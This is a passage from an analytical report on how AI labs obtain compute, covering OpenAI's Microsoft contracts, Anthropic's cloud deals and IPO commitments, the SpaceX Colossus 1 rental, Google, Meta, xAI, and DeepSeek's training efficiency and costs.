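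A more serious problem with the comparison than timing is that OpenAI's fast growth helped to cause the contract change. OpenAI and Microsoft changed their contract because OpenAI's demand for computing capacity had outgrown Microsoft's supply. Growth might also have continued under the old terms, since Microsoft could have rented the same Oracle and CoreWeave data centers and passed the capacity on to OpenAI, as it had already done with some of it. Investors were also offering AI labs far more money in 2025 than in 2023, regardless of the labs' contracts.

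A better test would compare OpenAI with labs whose supply terms stayed the same over those years. If OpenAI's compute had grown threefold in both years while the other labs' growth slowed from fourfold to twofold, the new terms might have helped OpenAI even though its own growth rate did not change. The comparison would still be weak because there are only a handful of labs, and they differ in their products, investors and technical problems.

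The April 2026 amendment is even harder to assess because it affects compute indirectly, through sales, and neither Amazon nor OpenAI has published how much business came from selling OpenAI's models on Amazon's cloud. Some customers who buy the models through Amazon may have moved from Azure. They would not be new users, though OpenAI may keep more of what they pay.

### What the partnership cost Microsoft's own models

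In 2019, Bill Gates wanted Microsoft to build frontier models itself, according to Nadella's deposition. Scott warned the board that gaps in experience and talent would make this slow and risky. Microsoft did have some experience with large models. In early 2020 it released a language model with 17 billion parameters, or weights, which was the largest made public at the time, though GPT-3 was later ten times larger.

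Nadella, who described the investment in OpenAI as a "one-way door", testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams. The partnership therefore sped up OpenAI's work partly by slowing Microsoft's own research. The field still gained overall if OpenAI used the computing power better, as Scott expected.

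Mustafa Suleyman, then the head of Microsoft's AI division, said in November 2025 that the earlier terms of the contract with OpenAI had barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own and had limited the size of the models it could train, measured in compute. Microsoft still built smaller models. In August 2025 it previewed MAI-1, trained on about 15,000 H100s, equal to roughly 4 percent of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2024.

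Microsoft had no frontier lab of its own, and its dependence on OpenAI became obvious in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman. Within about a day, Microsoft had prepared a new subsidiary to employ him and OpenAI's staff, at an estimated cost of $25 billion. Nadella later testified that the worst outcome would have been for those people to join a competitor.

The October 2025 agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before anyone declared it, its models would have to stay below certain compute thresholds. OpenAI described those thresholds as much larger than the systems then used to train leading models. The April 2026 announcement did not mention the thresholds, so they may still apply.

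Within weeks of the October agreement, Suleyman set up a superintelligence team. Ending the restriction may therefore add another frontier developer. In the short run, though, Microsoft cannot rent OpenAI any chips that the team is using for training.

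## Anthropic and its suppliers: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has never given a cloud company the exclusive right to supply it, whereas OpenAI relied on one main supplier for more than five years. Anthropic rents compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. All four develop competing models, and the first three also own part of Anthropic. When it raised $65 billion in May 2026, Anthropic described Claude as the first frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds.

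Anthropic disclosed many of its contracts in October 2026, when it published a prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. Outsiders can check only some of the contract terms against a second source. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared the prospectus with the filings of Anthropic's partners and counted 18 relationships, but Anthropic and the partner named each other in only four.

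### How the suppliers became shareholders

| Date | Investor | Investment | What Anthropic agreed to at about the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Google | About $300 million | Google as its "preferred" cloud provider |
| September 2023 | Amazon | Up to $4 billion | Amazon as its primary cloud provider |
| October 2023 | Google | Up to $2 billion | A cloud contract reportedly worth over $3 billion |
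| November 2024 | Amazon | Another $4 billion | Amazon as its primary training partner, and work on Amazon's chips |
| January 2025 | Google | About $1 billion | Nothing new announced |
| November 2025 | Microsoft and Nvidia | Up to $5 billion and up to $10 billion | $30 billion of spending on Azure |
| March 2026 | Google | $10 billion, with up to $20 billion more later | A new cloud contract with a minimum spend |
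| April 2026 | Amazon | $5 billion, with up to $20 billion more later | A new cloud contract with a minimum spend |
| November 2026 | Google, Nvidia and five other suppliers | $26 billion alongside the IPO | Nothing new announced |

Google made its second investment a month after Amazon's first. The timing suggests that neither wanted the other to have Anthropic to itself. But after ChatGPT's success, both would have needed a leading model to sell to their cloud customers even without a rival bidder.

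Much of the early money came as loans that convert into shares. Amazon's loans convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each, so every dollar Amazon lent at the lower conversion price became worth almost $40. Rijo's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded a gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026.

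Microsoft's investment, made three weeks after it renegotiated its contract with OpenAI, gave it a second source of frontier models. Nvidia invested because Anthropic was the most important customer for the chips that Amazon and Google had designed to replace Nvidia's, and the Azure contract brought Anthropic back to Nvidia hardware. Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists the two investments beside Anthropic's promise to spend $30 billion on Azure, twice as much as Microsoft and Nvidia together agreed to invest.

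The 2026 investments came with conditions. Google will provide up to $20 billion more through December 2030, partly on condition that Anthropic's revenue over the preceding 12 months reaches certain targets, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). Google had the option to buy shares alongside the IPO, which would reduce this sum by up to $10 billion, and it agreed to buy $10 billion worth. Amazon invests $5 billion at a time as Anthropic reaches milestones for the amount of compute it takes. By October, Amazon had invested $18 billion in total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), and another $15 billion was available.

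### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic committed to minimum spending with all three cloud companies in contracts it signed with Microsoft in November 2025, Google in March 2026 and Amazon in April 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) sets out the new figures Anthropic gave when it amended its prospectus on November 2. Zinner describes the SpaceX terms, which work differently.

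| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the problem |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or block by block for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
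| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | With 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

Anthropic has promised to use $121.3 billion worth of Google's cloud services by July 2033. If it uses less, it must pay Google the difference, with some exceptions set out in the contract. It must also pay Amazon for any shortfall in the cloud use it promised there. Anthropic can cancel Microsoft capacity that hasn't been delivered. This right may matter soon, because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving late.

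The three minimums add up to $276.2 billion, less than a third of Anthropic's total commitments. That total was $895.4 billion on November 2 and $900.9 billion in a further amendment on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic may never pay some of this money. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) classifies $213.8 billion as commitments that Anthropic can end or that depend on a supplier first obtaining financing, buildings or permits.

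Anthropic's largest single contract is to lease $161.2 billion of equipment from Broadcom, the chip company that helps Google design TPUs. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent as notes, which are promises to pay later, at 9 percent interest. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of paying it in cash. At that rate, $1 billion of postponed rent grows to about $1.56 billion in five years. The notes differ from circular spending because Broadcom lets Anthropic pay late but gives it no cash.

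Leases like these are part of a plan called Anthropic Direct. Other companies find the land and power and manage the data centers, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the plan as a way for Anthropic to depend less on its competitors. The plan also makes Anthropic more like a cloud company, with the long-term obligations of that business.

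Press reports before the IPO were sometimes misleading about the size of these commitments. In May, Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) repeated a report that Anthropic would pay Google $200 billion over five years. The minimum turned out to be much smaller and the period longer. But Anthropic has also agreed to buy more TPU capacity from Google and others for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. Anthropic does not include this purchase in its table of commitments. The $200 billion figure may have combined parts of both.

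### The SpaceX contract

Elon Musk's SpaceX became a supplier because it could not make good use of Colossus 1, the Memphis data center it had built to develop xAI's Grok models. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that SpaceX struggled to connect the site to its other data centers. Signals took too long to travel between them, and the chips did not match. These problems would have wasted much of the capacity in a large training run. Anthropic could use Colossus 1 as a standalone site, and in May 2026 it agreed to rent the data center for $1.25 billion a month.

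Under the terms that SpaceX described in June, either SpaceX or Anthropic could leave their deal at short notice, and it could have ended by early November. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Musk as writing, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." By October the companies had expanded the deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic expected in December, and had postponed the earliest date for giving notice to January 2027.

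The headline figure of $120.5 billion therefore greatly overstates what Anthropic must pay. If Anthropic gives notice on both agreements as soon as it can, both will be over by about the end of May 2027. Even at full price for all eight months from October to May, it would pay about $25 billion, a fifth of the headline figure. SpaceX, a competitor, has the same right to end the agreements, so it could take back a large share of Anthropic's compute within months.

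The deal is an unusually clear case of compute moving from one lab, xAI, to another, Anthropic. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reported in late November that SpaceX was making more than half its revenue by renting out compute while Musk put some of xAI's own projects aside. The field as a whole probably still moved faster, because SpaceX had been using Colossus 1 badly. The deal also fits awkwardly with the idea of an arms race, since a company determined to keep up with its rivals whatever it took would not rent them its chips.

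### Running one model on several kinds of chip

Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and has recently added GPUs from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor. All these chips spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers. TPUs and Trainium chips do this with large grids of simple units that pass numbers directly to their neighbors, so the chip fetches data from memory less often. Nvidia's GPUs combine multiplying units with thousands of more general processors, which makes them easier to program for new tasks.

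A lab can copy a trained model's weights to any chip, but running the model well is harder. For each kind of chip, engineers must write kernels, the short programs that run each calculation on it. They must also divide the model among many chips in a way that suits their memory size and network, then check that it still gives the same answers. Anthropic repeats much of this work for each kind of chip whenever it changes a model's design.

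Anthropic reported in September 2025 that it had traced weeks of user complaints about Claude getting worse to three faults, two of which involved TPUs. A wrong setting on some TPU servers made Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. In the other case, parts of a calculation rounded numbers differently and so produced different results for which word was most likely to come next. A hidden bug in Google's TPU software then sometimes dropped the most likely word. Anthropic took weeks to find the causes, partly because the symptoms differed between platforms.

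Anthropic has also built software that assigns each job to a chip. Forlini reports that Anthropic told investors this took "years of significant investment to build." As a result, Anthropic can use almost any capacity that comes on the market. It could fill Colossus 1 with work soon after SpaceX offered it, because it already knew how to run Claude on Nvidia's chips. A lab that had written all its software for Trainium would have needed months of preparation. But much of the cost of supporting another chip is the same for a lab of any size, so a small lab may do better with one supplier.

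### What Anthropic and Amazon gain from designing chips together

Since late 2024, Anthropic has worked with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip division, on new generations of the Trainium chip. Anthropic's engineers write kernels for Trainium, contribute to Amazon's software for it, and tell the chip's designers what future models will need.

To produce each word, a chip has to read a large part of the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the calculations. According to published specifications, Trainium2 has about two-thirds of the calculating speed of Nvidia's H100 but almost nine-tenths of its memory speed. If it is enough cheaper, it is a good buy for a lab that generates a lot of text. Labs generate text when they serve customers and during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results.

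Anthropic is a large enough customer to justify Amazon's work on a new chip, and skilled enough to find the chip's faults. Without such a customer, Amazon would have had to persuade thousands of smaller ones to rewrite their software for an unproven chip. In October 2025, Amazon opened Project Rainier, a group of data centers with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic's use. Using its own chips also reduces what Amazon pays Nvidia.

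Joint design carries risks for Anthropic. Only Amazon sells Trainium, so every kernel that Anthropic writes for the chip makes it harder to switch to another supplier. A new chip takes years to go from first design to working data center, so a lab that asks for more memory speed today has to predict what its models will look like then. Amazon, which is also a competitor, can learn something about Anthropic's plans from its requests. Anthropic has limited these risks by making a similar arrangement with Nvidia, which agreed in November 2025 to adapt future chips to Anthropic's models.

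### Shortages, and what new supply changed

For much of 2025 and 2026 Anthropic could not serve everyone who wanted to use Claude. In July 2025 it announced weekly limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, after some subscribers kept it running day and night. It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers. Demand then grew much faster than Anthropic had planned for. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes a scramble for capacity in 2026, after Claude Code and Cowork, a similar tool for office work, became popular. Anthropic acknowledged in April that its growth had made the service less reliable at busy times.

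The large contracts of that spring could not add capacity immediately. Amazon agreed to supply up to five gigawatts, and Google and Broadcom another five, but Anthropic (2026) expected the new TPU capacity to start arriving only in 2027. Colossus 1, which was already running, gave Anthropic more than 300 megawatts, with over 220,000 Nvidia chips, within about a month. On the day it announced the deal, Anthropic doubled subscribers' five-hour limit on Claude Code requests and removed the tighter limits it had imposed at peak times.

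Short-term capacity was expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company attributed the loss to spending $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under long contracts. A $2.0 billion charge for matching charitable donations also contributed. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure that quarter was $9.9 billion, so about half of it went on capacity the company had not secured in advance. SpaceX probably received most of that money, since the original rent for Colossus 1 alone was $3.75 billion a quarter.

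Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 is the best evidence that having several suppliers speeds up a lab. Under a contract like the one OpenAI had before 2025, Anthropic would have needed its main supplier's consent, and that supplier could have refused or taken months to decide. Without that restriction, Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter than in the whole first half of the year. Its first-half spending was already almost four times that of a year earlier. Part of the increase reflects higher prices, so its computing power grew by less than its spending.

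The usage limits, however, applied to models Anthropic had already released, and they don't show that a lack of chips delayed the training of its next one. A lab short of compute can limit customers' use to protect its research, or cut research to serve customers, and Anthropic has not published how it divided its compute during the shortage. The shortage may have slowed its research, but the public evidence is about access to Claude.

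### Do fixed payments force a lab to keep growing?

Anthropic has committed to paying its suppliers for years, but much of its own revenue is not guaranteed for long. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic told investors that to pay for the compute, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

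One could then argue that the contracts make slowing down too costly. If Anthropic delayed its next model by a year to study its risks, customers could switch to a better model from another lab, and Anthropic could lose sales while its payments stayed the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus in much this way. He notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI, and that it would slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry did too. Anthropic also warned investors that it might "imminently" reach its own safety policy's threshold for a dramatic acceleration of progress due to AI.

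A rough calculation suggests that the contracts constrain Anthropic less than they appear to. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion of the commitments fall due before the end of 2030. The calculation assumes that Anthropic's revenue and its costs other than compute stay at their levels in the third quarter of 2026.

| From October 2026 to December 2030 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue (17 quarters at $17.0 billion) | 288 |
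| Committed payments, mostly for compute | 452 |
| Other costs (17 quarters at about $5.7 billion) | 96 |
| Shortfall | 260 |
| Cash and investments in September 2026, plus money raised in the IPO and private sale | About 250 |
| Unused credit | 15 |

Anthropic raised roughly $92 billion before fees by selling about 1.1 billion of its own shares in the IPO, including the extra shares reported when the sale closed (Anthropic, 2026). Suppliers added $26 billion. With that money, Anthropic could just about meet its obligations until the end of 2030, even without growth.

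This calculation leaves out taxes, interest and the additional TPUs that Anthropic has agreed to buy. Nearly half of Anthropic's commitments fall due after 2030. The calculation also assumes that several times as much compute would bring in no additional revenue, which is very pessimistic. Dario Amodei has said that the company plans for a bad case, with growth lower than in about nine out of ten outcomes it considers possible. Anthropic could survive a one-year delay, but it could not keep paying indefinitely without growth.

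Anthropic can also move chips from research to serving customers, because it manages its compute as "a single, fungible pool," according to its prospectus. In the first half of 2026, its compute and infrastructure cost about $9 billion, but it spent only $2.4 billion on serving customers. Most of the remaining compute presumably went to research and training. If Anthropic paused a large training run during a shortage, it could sell that capacity or stop renting the most expensive part of it. Ending the SpaceX agreements alone would save about $37 billion a year at the full price.

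Slowing down costs a lab least when demand for AI is strong, because customers will pay to use the chips that researchers give up. This benefit shrinks over time as rivals release better models and cut their prices, since a lab with an aging model has to charge less for the same work. Redirecting chips to customers could pay for a pause of some months, but probably not one of several years unless the other labs paused too.

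If demand is weak, the same contracts can speed up research. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon whether or not it uses the capacity, so its researchers can use chips that customers don't need at almost no extra cost. Anthropic therefore has every reason to run more experiments, at least until it runs short of cash, whereas a lab that pays only for what it uses would save money by switching those chips off.

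### The influence of shareholders without votes

After the IPO, Amazon owns 14.7 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.7 percent. Amazon still holds loans that could raise its share to 23.8 percent. Their agreements with Anthropic cap Amazon's stake at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent, but each investor can waive its own cap, and Amazon seems to have done so.

These stakes give their holders almost no formal power over Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic partners such as Amazon and Google mainly hold Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them. The seven founders jointly control a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can appoint a majority of the directors. If Amazon sells its Class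 N shares to an outsider, they become ordinary voting shares, but the founders keep their voting majority.

Suppliers can still influence Anthropic through their contracts. Google may delay its next payments if Anthropic misses its revenue targets, and Amazon releases more money only as Anthropic takes more compute. Neither condition requires Anthropic to release a model on a certain date. But if Anthropic chose to grow more slowly, it could lose up to $15 billion from Amazon and up to $20 billion from Google (or $10 billion if Google's purchase alongside the IPO counts in full against that sum). These terms reward growth more directly than a shareholder vote would. However, Anthropic can more easily do without the money after raising well over $100 billion in November.

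Anthropic also relies on cloud companies for sales. Cloud marketplaces accounted for 48 percent of its sales in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers might put their own compute needs first and could learn enough about its business to compete with it more effectively.

Google's stake in Anthropic gives it only a weak reason to compete less aggressively with Claude. Google keeps all of the profit from a Gemini customer who brings in $100. If that customer chose Claude and Anthropic made the same profit, Google's share would be about $14, plus some income from the compute and perhaps a sales fee. When chips are scarce, Google would often do better to keep them for Gemini, unless Claude can win customers that Gemini can't.

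Google has so far kept selling Anthropic more, and the minimum value of their contract rose from $114.5 billion in the first prospectus to $121.3 billion in the amendment a week later. Google also depends on Anthropic, because the $200 billion deal that Reuters described would have made up more than 40 percent of the future cloud revenue Google had under contract. The comparable share for Amazon is about 19 percent. A supplier that cut Anthropic off would break its contract, frighten other customers and send a very large order to its competitors. OpenAI lacked this protection while Microsoft was its only supplier.

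## Developers without a cloud partner: Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs

OpenAI and Anthropic grew on cloud companies' money and chips, so their histories cannot show how fast a lab advances without a partner. Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese labs offer a rough comparison. Google and Meta have enormous profits to spend, xAI has Elon Musk's backing, and US export controls limit the chips that Chinese labs can buy. If money and compute were all a lab needed, Google and Meta should have kept up with the partnered labs or passed them, and the Chinese labs should have fallen far behind.

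### What Google saves by owning every layer

Google designs its own AI chips, the TPUs, runs them in its own data centers and trains its Gemini models on them. A lab that rents Nvidia's chips pays two profit margins that Google avoids, Nvidia's and the cloud company's. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 percent, so it charges roughly $4 for a chip that costs $1 to make. Suppose an Nvidia chip and a TPU do the same work, and each costs $10,000 to make and $20,000 to house and power over its life. Apart from Nvidia's markup, these figures are only illustrative:

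| Cost over the chip's life | Lab renting an Nvidia chip | Google using a TPU |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chip | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Chip supplier's markup | $30,000 (Nvidia) | $10,000 (Broadcom) |
| Building, network and power | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Cloud company's markup | $20,000 | None |
| Total | $80,000 | $40,000 |

The real saving is probably smaller, because large labs negotiate discounts and Google has to pay the engineers who design each new TPU. During a shortage, Google also forgoes the $80,000 that a customer such as Anthropic might pay for a TPU when it gives that TPU to the Gemini team instead.

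Owning computing infrastructure can save time as well as money. Google's researchers can order capacity without negotiating a contract, and the company controls the network between its sites. In 2023, it trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centers at once. SpaceX struggled to make that kind of connection at Colossus 1.

Yet Gemini's progress has been uneven. Gemini 3 was good enough in November 2025 to make Sam Altman declare a "code red" at OpenAI. In 2026 Google then went more than seven months without releasing a model above Flash, its smaller and cheaper line. That gap ended on September 30 with Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 53 points on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a combination of several tests. This matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was 23 points above Google's previous large model (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Four weeks later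 Google took first place with 59 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). By November 19 its newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked third, according to Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026).

*谷歌推出了个“做题家”* (2026), a commentary by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, attributes Google's lag to a disappointing model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, and staff turmoil. As far as outsiders can tell, a lack of chips was not the cause. The commentary also reports that Argon came from Google's largest initial training run so far, so abundant compute may have helped Google recover quickly. Over the whole period, though, Google owned everything from its chips to its chatbot and did about as well as two labs that rented nearly all their compute.

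Customers do not always see the savings either. Argon generated an average of 62,000 tokens per task in the index, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra. A task cost $3.98 with Argon at Google's standard prices and $3.26 with Astra. Google halved its prices for the launch, which made Argon cheaper. A company with low hardware costs can afford such a discount for longer than a lab that rents its hardware, but a price cut is not evidence of faster research.

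### What Meta's spending bought

Meta builds data centers mainly for its own products and planned up to $145 billion of capital spending for 2026, so it is a good test of whether money is enough to compete in the AI race. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) put Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 points on an index where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

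This comparison makes Meta look weaker than it is, because the company also has a stronger model, Muse Wonder Full, which it offers only to subscribers to its coding tool. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reported that it scored 56 in October, three points above GPT-6 Astra and two below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 came out after both Meta models. The 56 may not be comparable with the November scores, since Artificial Analysis revises its tests. It gave an earlier Meta model, Muse Spark 1.2, 54 points in August and 57 in September. Rankings from a single day are a more reliable way to compare models, and in early September Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) ranked Meta's best model behind only two of Anthropic's.

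The $145 billion figure is also misleading. It pays for buildings and chips that will last for years. Many of them were not running when Meta trained Muse Wonder, and some are used to recommend videos and choose advertisements. Spread over five years, that is $29 billion a year. Anthropic, which rents, paid about $19 billion for compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $25 billion a year. The gap in resources between the two companies' AI labs is therefore much smaller than the gap between their headline figures.

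Epoch AI's estimates of the compute each lab used at the end of 2025 confirm this. The table sets them beside the scores in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026), from early August 2026:

| Lab | Compute, in H100 equivalents | Best model listed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Claude Opus 5 | 61 |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 |
| Moonshot (China) | No estimate | Kimi K3 | 57 |
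| Meta | 1.00 million | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 |
| xAI | 0.62 million | Grok 4.5 | 54 |

Google DeepMind had more compute than any of these labs except OpenAI, but none of its models was among the leaders that Artificial Analysis named that day. Meta had five-sixths of Anthropic's compute and scored seven points lower, while xAI matched Meta's score with much less compute. Five labs are too few for a serious statistical test, and each divides its compute differently between research and customers. Still, among labs that all have hundreds of thousands of chips, compute does not predict the ranking well.

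In July, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the company was focusing on strong models "at very low cost" (Fortune, 2026). That focus may explain Muse Spark's lower scores, but it cannot explain Muse Wonder's, because Artificial Analysis spent $6.95 per task to run Muse Wonder, more than twice what it had paid for GPT-6 Astra in September.

Meta's problem in 2025 was more likely its people and methods than a shortage of chips. Its Llama 4 models disappointed developers that April, although the company owned some of the world's largest stocks of AI chips. Meta then invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new lab, and offered leading researchers enormous pay packages. A year after Llama 4, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) ranked the new lab's first model behind only three others. According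 to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the company trained the later Wonder models in Prometheus, its gigawatt-scale data center, 14 months after it began to overhaul its AI work. Meta could hardly have recovered so fast without its money and chips.

### Why xAI built its own data center

xAI began as an ordinary cloud customer. It trained Grok 2 on about 24,000 H100s that it rented from Oracle, and the two companies discussed a much larger contract. Those talks ended in July 2024. Musk wrote at the time that xAI had to be faster than any other AI company to compete, and that building the next cluster itself was the only way to catch up.

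xAI put 100,000 Nvidia GPUs in a disused appliance factory in Memphis and says it had them working in 122 days. It saved time by using an existing building and by running gas turbines while it waited for more power from the grid. Local groups objected that xAI had no air pollution permits for the turbines. In February 2025, 19 months after Musk announced the company, xAI released Grok 3, which rivaled the best models from OpenAI and Google.

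xAI therefore shows that a new lab could reach the frontier without a long-term cloud partner. It also suggests that a partner could be the slower choice, at least for a customer that wanted one very large machine as soon as possible. But few founders could copy it. xAI raised about $12 billion in 2024, and investors were betting largely on Musk, who had already built factories and rockets.

Musk's explanation is unusually direct evidence that xAI built a data center because its rivals were ahead, though this motive is consistent with a patent race as well as an arms race. Building quickly did not ensure that xAI could use everything it built, and by 2026 it was renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

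### How DeepSeek trained V3 and R1

The Chinese lab DeepSeek seemed to show that a developer needed far less compute than the American companies were buying. It belongs to the founder of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale to China in 2022. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

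V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Many of its layers contain 256 small networks, known as experts, and one more that every token passes through. A part of the model called the router sends each token to eight of the 256. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The earlier rule for training compute, applied only to the weights in use, gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 calculations

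DeepSeek's V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights to process each token, so it needs about one-eighteenth of the calculations that a model of that size would need if it used all its weights. The saving is smaller compared with a conventional model of the same quality, which would not need to be so large. Training V3 took about a sixth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.

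A model with experts is hard to train efficiently. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. DeepSeek added a small adjustment to each expert's score in the router, lowering it for overloaded experts and raising it for underused ones. Its engineers also scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data for one batch while calculating another, which hid much of the delay from the H800's slow connections.

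DeepSeek did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The shorter numbers take half the memory, and the chip can multiply them about twice as fast. But rounding errors can build up and spoil the training, so DeepSeek kept the most sensitive steps in higher precision.

Another method mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run. As a language model writes, it stores information about every earlier token, and in a long conversation this data fills the chip's memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the data. In V3's predecessor, this and related changes cut the stored data by 93 percent compared with an older DeepSeek model, so each chip could serve more users at once.

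DeepSeek built R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, on V3. It trained the model on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and training made the better-than-average answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, in proportion to their distance from the average. For example, if only the first of four answers is right, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.25. The first answer is then 0.75 above the average and the others are 0.25 below. Other methods train a second large model to estimate how good an answer should be, an expense DeepSeek avoided. In an experimental version trained only this way, the success rate on AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 71 percent.

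### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million, the source of the widely quoted figure of under $6 million. DeepSeek stated in its technical report that this sum excludes earlier research and experiments. The sum also excludes salaries and the price of the chips. In September 2025, DeepSeek disclosed in *Nature* that R1's additional training cost $294,000 by the same kind of calculation.

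The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, and that the servers cost about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek has not confirmed the estimate. But even a much smaller stock of chips would have cost far more than the $6 million price of DeepSeek's final training run, which many news stories compared with American companies' entire data center budgets.

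Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a fairer comparison in January 2025. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. As a competitor, he had a reason to play down the achievement. But if methods improve three- to tenfold a year, a lab should be able to match a ten-month-old model at a fraction of its cost. DeepSeek's engineering was excellent, but V3's performance for its cost was roughly what that trend would predict.

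### American spending after DeepSeek

Investors at first took R1 as a sign that AI would need fewer chips. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost 17 percent of its value, nearly $600 billion. The companies that bought its chips did not cut their plans:

| Company | First plan for 2025 after R1's release | Plan by October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $60 to $65 billion (January 24) | $70 to $72 billion |
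| Alphabet | $75 billion (February 4) | $91 to $93 billion |
| Amazon | About $100 billion (February 6) | About $125 billion |

On the day of the crash, Satya Nadella cited the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. If the cost of answering a question falls by 90 percent and people ask 15 times as many questions, total spending rises by half. Reasoning models like R1 also use more compute for each question. Nadella and the other executives had spending plans to defend, but the later shortage of compute supports their view that demand would grow.

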